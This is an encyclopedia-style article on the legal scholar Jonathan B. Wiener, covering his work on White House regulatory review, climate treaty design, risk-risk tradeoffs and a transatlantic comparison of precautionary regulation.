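# Jonathan B. Wiener: career and work on risk regulation

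## Education, government posts and career at Duke

Jonathan B. Wiener is an American legal scholar at Duke University, in Durham, North Carolina, who studies how governments regulate risks to health, safety and the environment. He worked on climate and regulatory policy in the US government from 1989 to 1993, joined Duke in 1994 and was president of the Society for Risk Analysis in 2008. His best-known work is about how regulation can reduce one danger while raising another, and how American and European policies differ.

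In this field, risk means the likelihood of an adverse outcome combined with its severity. Risk regulation is law and policy meant to reduce risks to health, safety, the environment or society, such as limits on soot from power plants, crash standards for cars and capital rules for banks. Nearly all of it has costs, so much of the debate is about how strict a rule should be.

Benefit-cost analysis, the usual American tool for that question, compares all the expected gains and losses of a policy, in money where possible. Suppose a rule would cost industry $300 million and prevent 50 deaths each year. If the agency values each death avoided at $10 million, the benefits are $500 million and exceed the costs. Economists infer values like this from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Disputes about the method mostly concern the inputs, such as how to price a life or a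 wetland and how heavily to discount harms to later generations.

Regulatory review is the White House's examination of agencies' major draft rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, carries it out. An agency sends OIRA its draft rule with an analysis of the rule's benefits and costs, and waits for OIRA to finish before publishing the rule.

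Precaution means acting against a risk before the harm is certain or has occurred, as when a government bans a chemical based on animal tests rather than waiting until workers fall ill. Acting early can prevent irreversible harm, but it can also waste money on a false alarm or push people towards a worse substitute.

### From Harvard to Duke

Wiener earned an A.B. in economics from Harvard in 1984 and a law degree there in 1987. According to his Duke Law School faculty biography, he was a research assistant at the National Bureau of Economic Research and an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. He then clerked for Jack B. Weinstein, chief judge of a federal trial court in New York, in 1987–88, and for Stephen G. Breyer, a judge on the federal appeals court in Boston, in 1988–89. Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, also wrote about risk regulation. Thirty years after Breyer's 1993 book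 *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Wiener was still citing its complaint about regulators' "tunnel vision".

Wiener then worked in government from 1989 to 1993, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Wiener*. He served in the Justice Department's environment division, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Council of Economic Advisers, under Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. He helped negotiate the 1992 United Nations climate treaty, and in 1993 he helped draft Executive Order 12866, which still governs regulatory review.

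In Duke University's *Jonathan Wiener on Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, Wiener says he came to Duke to join its "multidisciplinary community". He has held posts in the law school, the Nicholas School of the Environment and the Sanford School of Public Policy. The dates below come from the university's list, *Jonathan B. Wiener*. Older biographies use the longer name that his chair had until Duke changed it in 2023.

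| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1994–98 | Associate professor of law at Duke; also in the Nicholas School from 1996 |
| 1999– | Professor of law |
| 1999–2004, 2012– | Professor in the Nicholas School's environmental policy faculty |
| 2003– | Professor of public policy (in the Sanford School since 2011) |
| 2004–23 | William R. and Thomas L. Perkins Distinguished Professor of Law |
| 2017– | Professor at Duke Kunshan University, in China |
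| 2023– | William R. Perkins Distinguished Professor of Law |
| 1999, 2010 | Visiting professor, Harvard Law School |
| 2005–06 | Visiting professor, EHESS and CIRED, Paris |
| 2007 | Visiting professor, University of Chicago Law School |
| 2008, 2011, 2014 | Visiting professor in Paris: Sciences Po, Dauphine, then Nanterre |
| 2023 | Visiting scholar, NYU Law School and the National Bureau of Economic Research |

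Outside the universities, he has been a fellow of Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute on environmental economics, since 2002 (Resources for the Future, *Jonathan B. Wiener*). He contributed to the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, sat on the board of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He has also written or edited several books on risk, most with co-authors.

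### Executive Order 12866

The 1993 order built on two decades of White House practice. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, trace that practice to 1971, when the Nixon administration began to circulate draft environmental, consumer and workplace-safety rules among agencies for comment. President Ford added an estimate of each rule's effect on inflation. President Carter required an analysis of costs and benefits for rules with major economic consequences, and Congress created OIRA in 1980. A year later, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 combined these practices by requiring agencies to send OIRA their proposed and final rules with an impact analysis, and to wait for OIRA to finish its review before publishing them.

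Clinton's order replaced Reagan's but kept that system. It directs agencies to "assess all costs and benefits of available regulatory alternatives", including the alternative of not regulating. Agencies must quantify costs and benefits as far as they usefully can, and also consider those they can't quantify. They should choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires something else, and they may adopt a rule only after a reasoned finding that its benefits justify its costs. The order requires the most analysis for rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more.

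The drafters deliberately changed the verb to "justify". Reagan's order had said that benefits must "outweigh" costs, which suggests a calculation. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the drafters wanted a broader word that would push officials to use judgement about the full range of effects. An agency can therefore defend a rule whose main benefit, such as privacy or dignity, is hard to price, though weak rules also become easier to defend. According to his biographies, Wiener helped draft the later order, but they do not link him to particular clauses.

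### Later work on regulatory review

Regulatory review gives agencies a reason to avoid it, and in 2014 Wiener and Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, examined the charge that they were doing so. They list twelve tactics. For example, an agency can split a large rule into smaller ones that fall below the threshold for review, or put a policy in a guidance document that OIRA does not examine. It can also write an analysis that is hard to check, settle a lawsuit on terms that require it to regulate, or leave the matter to the states.

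Mendelson and Wiener treat the contest as a repeated game because OIRA deals with the same agencies year after year. An agency that splits its rules may therefore face a warier reviewer later. They infer that guidance documents and rule-splitting, the tactics scholars had discussed most, may be among the least likely to succeed. Settlements and enforcement cases are harder for OIRA to see. They call these inferences conjectures, and the evidence then available was thin. Connor Raso had found earlier worries about guidance documents overstated, and a study by Alex Acs and Charles Cameron found no significant fall in the number of economically significant rules under OIRA review.

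The article proposes judging any remedy for avoidance as OIRA judges a rule, by weighing its benefits against its costs. Lower thresholds, spot checks, more staff for OIRA and stricter courts all have costs, and each may lead agencies to find new ways around review, so the best policy probably tolerates some avoidance. The proposal is sensible, but applying it requires estimates of how often agencies avoid review and what harm follows, and nobody had them. The article takes no position on whether avoidance was a serious problem.

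Wiener has pursued the same interest at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements. He was a public member and is now a senior fellow. In 2021 he and his Duke colleague Lori Bennear wrote a report for the conference on periodic review, in which agencies check the results of rules already in force. The Duke Center on Risk's *Research and Publications* lists the report among several of their joint papers on the subject.

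In April 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14094, which reaffirmed the 1993 order, and his administration proposed a new version of Circular A-4, the manual for agencies' benefit-cost analyses. In *Modernizing Regulatory Review*, Wiener welcomed both. He argued, though, that the debate over discount rates and the value of a life skipped an earlier step, because an agency has to identify all the important effects of a rule before it can price any of them. "Better to be comprehensive than narrowly precise", he wrote. He wanted the manual to include a checklist and a template table for listing possible side effects, good and bad. Because analysis takes staff and time, he wanted agencies to concentrate on effects large enough to change the ranking of the options, an approach he calls "proportionate analysis".

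One of his objections was that the draft manual classified countervailing risks (risks that a measure creates or increases while reducing the risk it targets) as "additional costs". This matters legally because courts have read some statutes as forbidding agencies to consider cost. Suppose option A would prevent 100 deaths but cause 60 through a side effect, while option B would prevent 80 and cause 10. If the side effects count as costs, an agency under such a statute must ignore them, and A looks better by 100 to 80. If they count as negative benefits, B is better, with a net 70 deaths prevented to A's 40. Where the agency may consider both costs and benefits, the classification doesn't affect the ranking.

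The bookkeeping argument is convincing because it depends only on how courts read statutes. His wider claim, that omitting an effect can sometimes be a larger error than using an outdated discount rate, is plausible but harder to assess, because the short essay gives no estimate of how often this happens.

### The order in 2026

Executive Order 12866 remains in force, and the second Trump administration has formally endorsed it, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. The additions that Wiener praised in 2023 are no longer in effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14094. The Biden revisions to Circular A-4 were also withdrawn, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, so agencies are using the 2003 version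 again. This has some benefit for Wiener's own subject, since he had pointed out that the 2003 text covered side effects at greater length than the 2023 draft.

Executive Order 12866 now also covers "independent" agencies, whose heads have traditionally had some protection from presidential control. These agencies used to be outside OIRA review, and Mendelson and Wiener listed becoming one among their twelve tactics for avoiding it. A presidential order in the Federal Register (2025) amended the relevant section of Executive Order 12866. Graham Owens, who works for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, writes in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* that independent agencies have since followed its procedures. Owens wants Congress to write the order into law, because any president can revoke it.

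Other directives work against it. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Wiener had described the milder version from Trump's first term as a "cost-cost" analysis because it set the costs of new rules against those of old ones and left out benefits. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reports another memo that shortens White House review and urges agencies to skip public comment on some repeals. The text Wiener helped draft seems to have lasted better than the practice it was meant to secure, at least where the government is removing rules.

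### The Society for Risk Analysis

The Society for Risk Analysis is a non-profit scholarly association, founded in the United States around 1980, whose members include toxicologists, engineers, economists, psychologists and lawyers. Wiener joined its council in 2001 and was president in 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, described him in a biography that year as the first law professor or lawyer to hold the post. Duke's current biographies do not include this claim.

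His main aim as president of the Society for Risk Analysis was to make the American society international. In his first message, in the society's *RISK newsletter* (2008), he told members that risks cross borders and that analysts "cannot remain insular". He also asked them to study how people respond to rules, since terrorists, business managers and officials may react in ways that shift a risk instead of reducing it. That June he chaired the council's vote to create a Latin American branch and announced the result at the society's world congress in Guadalajara, Mexico.

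Only two of the society's fifteen council members came from outside the United States, by Wiener's count in his message in the third-quarter 2008 issue of its *RISK newsletter*. He and the council rejected creating a separate American branch or a new global body above the existing society, and instead gave a committee of regional presidents a larger role. In the same message, he defended the profession against people who fear that analysis delays action, writing that "the opposite of analysis is not action; it is sanctimony". This reply is incomplete because analysis does sometimes cause delay, and he concedes this in his own case for proportionate analysis.

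In his last message in the Society for Risk Analysis' *RISK newsletter* (fourth quarter, 2008), written during the financial crisis and the presidential campaign, Wiener turned to American government. He argued that White House review, which covered new environmental and safety rules, should extend to banking and counterterrorism, to legislation, and to decisions to deregulate or do nothing. He also suggested a White House Council of Risk Analysts to advise the president. The next year, the Obama administration invited ideas for changing regulatory review, and Wiener chaired a group of eighteen past presidents of the society that sent in recommendations (*RISK newsletter*, 2009).

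According to Duke University, the society has honoured him three times. He received the Chauncey Starr award, for analysts aged 40 or under, in 2003 and became a fellow in 2008. In 2014 he won the service award named after Richard J. Burk, the society's long-time executive secretary. He also co-chaired the 2012 world congress in Sydney.

### Centers at Duke

Wiener was founding faculty director of the Duke Center for Environmental Solutions from 2000 to 2005. The university then expanded it into what is now the Nicholas Institute for Energy, Environment & Sustainability, and he chaired the institute's faculty advisory committee from 2007 to 2010. From 2007 to 2015 he directed the law school's joint degree in international and comparative law. He then co-directed Rethinking Regulation, a program in Duke's ethics institute, until 2019.

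Since 2018 he has co-directed the Duke Center on Risk with Mark Borsuk, a professor of civil and environmental engineering. The center's *Meet our Team* describes a university-wide program of research, teaching and public engagement on how to detect, analyse, regulate and reduce risk. Wiener told Duke University that he had wanted to start such a center since his year as the society's president. The center began with informal sessions where more than 25 faculty members gave short talks and named the kinds of colleague they hoped to work with. Much of its recent research deals with proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which could limit climate change but would bring dangers of their own. In 2025 Wiener and Chase Hamilton published an article on regulating risks in outer space.

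## Climate policy: the 1992 treaty and proposals for its successors

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change is the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Governments negotiated it in 1991 and 1992, and 154 of them signed it at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Wiener worked on it for the United States in his first government job, and his early scholarship then focused mainly on the design of climate treaties.

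### Wiener's part in the talks

Wiener came to the subject through Richard B. Stewart (1940–2023), a scholar of administrative and environmental law. Stewart left Harvard in 1989 to head the Justice Department's environment division and resigned in 1991 to return to teaching, according to the Department of Justice's *Richard B. Stewart*. In the 1980s he had argued for emissions trading, in which a government caps total pollution and lets firms buy and sell allowances to emit. In *Foreword*, Stewart (2021) notes that he favoured it for reasons of fairness and democratic accountability as well as cost.

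Wiener was Stewart's special assistant from 1989 to 1991. According to his Duke Law School CV, he helped negotiate the Convention and draft the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He also attended the Rio summit, after moving to the White House science office.

Independent sources confirm that the idea he worked on was important, but give less detail about him. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, Hecht and Tirpak, two Environmental Protection Agency officials, describe the "comprehensive approach" as one of three principles of US policy in the talks. The others were to take only measures worth having anyway and to keep targets non-binding. European Community countries, which wanted binding limits on carbon dioxide, accepted all three reluctantly. NYU Law's *In Memoriam* credits Stewart with leading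 the development of the US position. Duke's publications database lists the government task force's 1991 report on the approach, *A Comprehensive Approach to Addressing Potential Climate Change*, under Wiener's name.

The State Department ran the negotiations. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), its first climate team consisted of the officials Reinstein, Reifsnyder and Kinney and the lawyer Sue Biniaz. Wiener therefore seems to have been an important staff author of the American position on which gases to cover. It is unclear how much of the treaty's wording he drafted.

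### The comprehensive approach

In the late 1980s, most proposals for a climate treaty dealt with carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Wiener argued for the comprehensive approach, which covers all major greenhouse gases, their sources and their sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon. He made the case in a short article in 1990 and, with Stewart, in a longer one in 1992. He restated it a decade later in a book chapter, *Designing Global Climate Regulation*, where he estimated that carbon dioxide accounted for only about half of the warming potential of 1980s emissions.

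Adding emissions of different gases requires a common scale, usually global warming potential. This compares the heat a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen period, normally a century, with the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. Wiener used values of about 20 for methane and 300 for nitrous oxide. A country multiplies its emissions of each gas by that gas's value, adds the results and subtracts what its sinks absorb. The treaty limits the total, and each country decides which gases to cut.

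Limiting only carbon dioxide can make warming worse. Wiener's main example is replacing coal with natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide for the same energy but is almost pure methane, some of which escapes from wells and pipes. A power plant that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from coal would emit 500 tonnes after switching, from burning about 182 tonnes of methane. The table adds the leaked methane, converted to tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at two weights.

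| Share of gas that leaks | Total with methane at 20 | Total with methane at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 2% | 570 | 800 |
| 6% | 730 | 1,430 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 2,480 |

Under a rule that counted only carbon dioxide, every row would show a 50% cut. Wiener says methane leakage of 6% would cancel the benefit, but his own round figures give a threshold of about 12%. A 6% threshold requires a weight for methane of about 43, which implies a period much shorter than a century. The 1990 *Science* paper *A comparison of the contribution of various gases to the greenhouse effect* put the threshold at 3 to 6%. The IPCC's latest assessment gives fossil methane a weight of about 30 over a century and just over 80 over 20 years, so the threshold depends heavily on the period chosen.

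Whether switching to gas reduces warming also depends on the country. *Why natural gas for CO2 and climate control?* reports a study funded by the US gas industry's research institute and the Environmental Protection Agency. The study put American leakage at 1.4% of production in 1992 and concluded that switching to gas did reduce warming. Wiener accepted that American systems rarely lost more than 2%, but warned about Europe, where much of the replacement gas would come from Russia and leakage often exceeded 6%. A rule that covers only carbon dioxide can therefore backfire, though it probably would not have in the United States.

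The economic argument is that covering all gases lets a country choose the cheapest cuts. Suppose a country must cut 100 units, and each unit of carbon dioxide costs $50 to cut. If it can instead cut 40 units by capturing methane from landfills at $10 each, its bill falls from $5,000 to $3,400. Wiener cites a US Department of Energy estimate that covering all gases would lower the cost of one American target by 75%, or by 90% with sinks included. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated a worldwide saving of at least 60% on the Kyoto targets. These figures come from models, which tend to assume that governments and firms find and use the cheapest cuts, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, since a country with more options can always ignore the expensive ones.

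### Objections, and what the Convention adopted

Critics doubted that governments could measure methane from rice fields or carbon in forests as accurately as they measure fuel. Wiener replied that measurement improves once money depends on it, and that officials need these measurements anyway to know whether a carbon dioxide policy is working.

The weights are also open to dispute. Schmalensee (1993), in *Comparing Greenhouse Gases for Policy Purposes*, objected that global warming potential compares gases by heat, when a sound policy would compare them by the damage they do over time. Methane mostly disappears within a couple of decades, while some carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries, so a country that cuts methane to emit more carbon dioxide creates a longer-lasting problem. Wiener concedes that the index is imperfect but points out that ignoring a gas gives it a weight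 of zero, which is worse. That is a good answer to people who would leave methane out, but not to those who would set a separate limit for each gas. Separate limits would cost more, but they would prevent harmful switching without any need to convert between gases.

Many people in the talks also suspected that the approach was an excuse for delay. When the first negotiating session opened in February 1991, critics saw the American emphasis on gases that other agreements covered as a diversion from carbon dioxide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming*. These gases included CFCs, refrigerants that the 1987 Montreal Protocol was already phasing out, so a country could have counted those cuts towards a climate target while its carbon dioxide emissions rose. The suspicion was reasonable, because the same administration was refusing any binding limit. But Stewart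 and Wiener wanted limits, and the case for covering every gas doesn't depend on refusing them.

Some critics proposed starting with carbon dioxide and adding other gases later. Wiener expected the countries and industries that did best under the narrow rule to resist its expansion. He also thought nobody would develop ways to measure and cut the other gases in the meantime. A later proposal, *Building an Effective Climate Regime*, puts short-lived pollutants before carbon dioxide, because countries know how to cut them and get cleaner air at home by doing so.

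Later experience partly supports Wiener. The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with carbon dioxide alone and added some other gases in 2013, so expansion was slow but possible. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down one family of refrigerants, HFCs, suggests that a narrow agreement can succeed where industry has substitutes ready.

The Convention adopted the approach in several places. Under Article 3, climate policies should "be comprehensive, cover all relevant sources, sinks and reservoirs of greenhouse gases" (United Nations, 1992). Article 4 requires national inventories of emissions and removals for all greenhouse gases except those covered by the Montreal Protocol, which addressed the complaint about CFCs. It also directs countries to take account of "the respective contributions of such gases to climate change" when they calculate their emissions,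 which is the idea behind a common scale.

The 1992 Convention set no binding limit on emissions, and Wiener explains in his chapter *Policy Design for International Greenhouse Gas Control* that a formal trading system could not function without such a cap. The Convention did allow countries to carry out measures jointly, which opened the way to trading through individual projects.

### *Reconstructing Climate Policy*

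The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrial countries. It covered six classes of gas, gave credit for sinks and allowed emissions trading, all of which the United States had sought. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. *Reconstructing Climate Policy* (Stewart and Wiener, 2003) described the American delegation as "a wallflower at its own victory party" when the remaining countries agreed, later in 2001, on rules for the features that the United States had wanted.

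Stewart and Wiener found three faults in the protocol. First, it set limits before settling the rules on trading and sinks, so no government could tell what compliance would cost, a problem the 2001 agreements partly fixed. Second, the protocol placed no limits on developing countries, even in principle or at a later date. Third, its targets were short-term and arbitrary. Stewart and Wiener wanted a long-term path for emissions, chosen by weighing the benefits of each cut against its cost.

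They proposed that the United States and China set up a parallel system and then enter a revised Kyoto Protocol together. The United States produced about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases and China over 13% of its carbon dioxide. If only one of them accepted limits, it would bear the costs while the whole world shared the benefit, and some of its industry would move to the other country. The other country's economy would then depend more on emissions, making it even more expensive to join later.

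In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty without meaningful participation by developing countries. Those countries replied that rich nations had caused most of the problem, and Stewart and Wiener thought this reply was largely justified. In "Practical Climate Change Policy", a shorter version of their argument published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they wrote that the United States and China "will not join a serious climate regime without each ...".

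Emissions trading was meant to make joining profitable for China. The plan would give China more allowances than it needed, a surplus called "headroom". Suppose China would emit 100 units without a treaty and receives 105 allowances. It cuts 20 units at $5 a unit and sells 25 allowances to American firms at $15 each. China earns $375, spends $100 and gains $275. If cutting those 25 units at home would have cost the American firms $30 a unit, they pay $375 instead of $750.

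One objection is that five of the 25 allowances represent no cut in emissions. Environmentalists called such allowances "hot air" and had already complained that Kyoto gave them to Russia, whose emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. Stewart and Wiener reply that nobody can force a sovereign country to join a treaty, so somebody has to pay for its participation.

In the example above, negotiators could remove the extra emissions by lowering the American limit by five units. That would cost American firms $150 and still leave them $225 better off. Setting the starting figure is harder, because a country whose allowances are based on its forecast emissions has a reason to exaggerate the forecast. American politicians would also have to defend large payments to Chinese firms.

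Stewart and Wiener's plan was one of many competing proposals, and no government adopted it. *Thirteen Plus One*, by Aldy, Barrett and Stavins, compared the Kyoto Protocol with thirteen alternative designs.

### Local policy and China

While the federal government stayed out, California and other states passed climate laws. In *Think Globally, Act Globally* (2007), Wiener doubted that state laws were a good way to deal with a global problem. A state produces a small share of emissions, and its industry or electricity purchases can shift across the border. Its residents pay the full cost of a cut but receive a tiny part of the benefit.

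Defenders of state action reply that states can test policies and put pressure on the federal government. According to Stewart, the lawyer Annie Petsonk, who worked with him in government, later judged that California's trading system had cut emissions substantially at low cost. Her assessment supports the claim that states can test policies, but Wiener's objection concerns global emissions, which also depend on what happens outside California.

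In a 2008 article in the *UCLA Law Review*, Wiener argued that China's leaders could accept limits on emissions out of self-interest, especially if emissions trading lowered the cost. Some scholars thought that only a moral appeal could persuade China, because it would lose from limiting its emissions or might even gain from a warmer climate. Wiener thought that these forecasts were out of date and that moral pressure from Americans might backfire. Newer research showed greater damage to China, and burning less coal would also clean the air in its cities. Chinese leaders had a further reason to act if they feared that droughts and floods would cause unrest.

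Wiener returned to the IPCC as a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation in its fifth assessment (2014). The chapter assesses climate agreements by their environmental effect, economic performance, fairness and institutional feasibility. A large team wrote it to review other people's research, so it is a poor guide to his own opinions.

### Kyoto's failure, Paris and the American withdrawal

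The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States and without limits on China's emissions. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, whose article Stewart summarises, judges the protocol largely a failure and blames the weak commitment of the largest polluters. His assessment fits what Stewart and Wiener predicted in 2003.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 partly followed their proposals. The United States and China announced their emissions goals together in 2014 and formally joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016. The agreement also refers to a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases, in line with the comprehensive approach. China's early pledges dealt mainly with carbon dioxide, but its 2035 target, announced in September 2025, covers all greenhouse gases.

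The rest of the Paris design is very different. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and faces criticism from others if it falls short. The agreement has no common cap and no headroom. It permits trading between countries, but trading did little to bring in the two largest emitters. Being able to choose their own targets made Paris much easier for them to join than the bargain Stewart and Wiener had proposed.

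In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Convention, which takes effect a year after formal notice. Stewart and Wiener had argued that a well-designed treaty would serve American interests, and most of their proposals make emissions cuts cheaper. But lower costs matter little to a government that sees no benefit in cutting emissions. China has remained in the Paris Agreement, which is slight evidence against the claim that neither country would take part without the other. The evidence is weak because staying in requires little of China beyond what it has already chosen to do.

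## Studies of how governments have regulated risk

In three other books, which he edited with colleagues, Wiener studied what governments had done, whereas his climate proposals relied on forecasts of what a treaty would do. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) collects case studies of measures with side effects. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) adds a statistical comparison of the United States and Europe, and *Policy Shock* (2017) traces how governments responded to disasters.

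### Case studies: *Risk vs. Risk*

Wiener's co-editor was John Graham, a policy analyst who founded the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis and ran OIRA, the White House office for regulatory review, from 2001 to 2006. Graham and Wiener gathered cases in which people reduced one danger but increased another. The cases involve subjects including hormone treatment for menopause, pesticides, drinking water and lead recycling.

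Officials face a risk-risk tradeoff when a measure reduces its target risk but raises a countervailing risk as a side effect. Graham and Wiener sort these tradeoffs into four types, depending on whether the countervailing risk is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: after a ban on cyclamate, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which came under the same suspicion | Risk substitution: putting less chlorine in drinking water may prevent cancers but lets more microbes survive |
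| **Different people** | Risk transfer: recycling car batteries moves lead exposure to smelter workers and their neighbours | Risk transformation: stricter fuel-economy rules cut pollution but may put more people in small cars that protect them less in a crash |

When a measure creates a different kind of harm, regulators can easily overlook it because dealing with that harm is often another agency's job. When the new risk falls on different people, the measure also raises a question of fairness, even if it reduces the total harm.

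In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) applied the book's model to car airbags, using figures from the federal road safety agency. By early 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The net gain was 132 lives, but one child died for about every five people saved. Driver-side airbags had a much better record, saving 1,500 lives and killing 19 drivers.

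Suppose a weaker passenger airbag would have killed only 12 children but saved only 130 people. The net gain would fall to 118, so more people would die overall even though fewer children did. Graham and Wiener draw the best available combinations as a curve, the "risk protection frontier". Moving along the curve gives up some protection against one risk for more protection against the other. A "smart" airbag that both saved more adults and killed fewer children would shift the whole curve outwards. They call this a risk-superior move, a measure that reduces several risks together instead of exchanging one for another. Such moves often depend on new technology, so they may not be available when officials must decide.

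A single official who bore the full consequences of both risks could presumably weigh them sensibly. Wiener thinks regulators often fail to weigh them this way because agencies specialise, organised groups are heard more than the people who bear the side effects, and studying side effects costs money. He returned to the problem in a 2021 article that, according to Stewart, deals with agencies' disregard for people whose interests are peripheral to their programs.

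The 1998 article compares regulation with medicine, where "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment. Harvard researchers who reviewed more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State had found that treatment caused injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. Wiener had no comparable rate for regulation. He gave a long list of examples to show how widespread tradeoffs were, but warned that he was not vouching for each one. He thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm.

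He also rejected the rule "do no harm", since a measure with side effects can still be worth adopting. He argued that agencies should reduce overall risk as much as possible, counting the risks they add, and should stop studying side effects once further analysis would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. This stopping rule is sound in principle but hard to apply, because an agency rarely knows the cost of a mistake it has not yet found.

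### The argument over side benefits

The book appeared when many environmentalists distrusted risk analysis. Esty noted in a review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just dropped risk from the agency's guiding principles. Environmentalists thought putting risk at the centre of the agency's work held back regulation.

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued more specifically that analysts of tradeoffs looked for unintended harms and ignored unintended benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts, adopted to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Suppose a rule prevents 40 deaths from its target risk, causes 15 through one side effect and prevents 20 through another. The rule saves 45 lives, but an analyst who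 counts only the harmful side effect would put the figure at 25.

Rascoff and Revesz thought White House review and the courts made this bias worse. In one case, opponents of a limit on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs, objected that ozone also screens out ultraviolet light. A federal appeals court ordered the EPA to consider the cataracts and skin cancers that reducing ozone might cause. The agency later judged them negligible compared with the health benefits of the limit.

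Graham and Wiener had discussed "coincident risk reductions", but expected them to be less common than countervailing risks. They reasoned that organised groups press officials to move risks onto people who have no part in the decision, while no similar pressure produces accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz replied that this reasoning applies only to tradeoffs that shift risk to other people, which are two of the four types, and only when lobbying causes them. They also argued that lobbies check one another. Even the book's chapter on drinking water described the EPA negotiating with both industry and community leaders.

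This rebuttal is convincing about the theory, but neither pair counted side effects in a representative set of rules to find out which kind is more common.

Rascoff and Revesz also disagreed with Graham and Wiener about what counts as a countervailing risk. In 1992 OIRA held up a workplace rule on more than 600 air contaminants, arguing that its cost would reduce workers' incomes and so harm their health. Graham and Wiener do not count such effects, because any expensive policy can have them, whether or not it is meant to reduce risk. Rascoff and Revesz answered that the same is true of direct side effects, since many policies that have nothing to do with safety also cause accidental harm.

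In practice Wiener has accepted the main criticism. His concept of a risk-superior move already requires an analyst to notice when a measure reduces more than one risk. The 2003 manual for agencies' analyses, issued while Graham ran OIRA, includes a section on "ancillary impacts", which the National Academies list among the milestones of the field. It tells agencies to consider side benefits as well as side harms. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) urged analysts to consider multiple impacts rather than single ones. In 2023, when he criticised the manual that OIRA produced under Revesz, he proposed a checklist that covers both good and bad side effects.

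### Quantitative comparison: *The Reality of Precaution*

In the 1990s and 2000s many people believed that Europe had become more cautious than the United States, citing its resistance to genetically modified food and its adoption of the precautionary principle. Wiener tested this belief with three co-editors: Michael Rogers, a former policy adviser at the European Commission; James Hammitt, a Harvard economist; and Peter Sand, who taught international environmental law in Munich.

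About a dozen chapters of the book compare how Europe and the United States treated particular risks, and the results are mixed. Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. The editors could have produced almost any overall verdict by choosing different cases, so they also wanted a random sample.

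The method comes from *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, an earlier study by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005). They searched for every published list of risks they could find and collected 11,992 entries from 403 lists. After removing entries for other regions and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from nuclear power to police work. They then drew 100 of these at random.

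For each risk, two researchers independently judged which side had the stricter regulation in every year from 1970 to 2004, and settled their differences by discussion. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. If Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States matched it in 1990, the chemical would score +1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of 0.29. The average therefore reflects how early each side regulated as well as how strictly. The researchers calculated a second set of scores that gave less weight to uncertain judgements.

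The average over all risks and years was very close to zero. The table groups the 100 risks by their pattern over the period.

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or otherwise complex | 12 |

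Between the first five years and the last five, the average score moved towards Europe by 0.12, or by 0.06 when weighted for confidence. This is a small change on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to between three and six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American to stricter European regulation while the rest did not change. The score for ecological risks moved most, by 0.19.

Some of the apparent equality reflects missing information. The researchers scored a tie when they found no regulation on either side, as with 12 of the 33 risks in the first row, or when the rules were too different to compare. For ozone, for example, Europe set a lower limit but let cities exceed it on 26 days a year, while the United States allowed only one day. Records from the 1970s were harder to find, especially in languages other than English.

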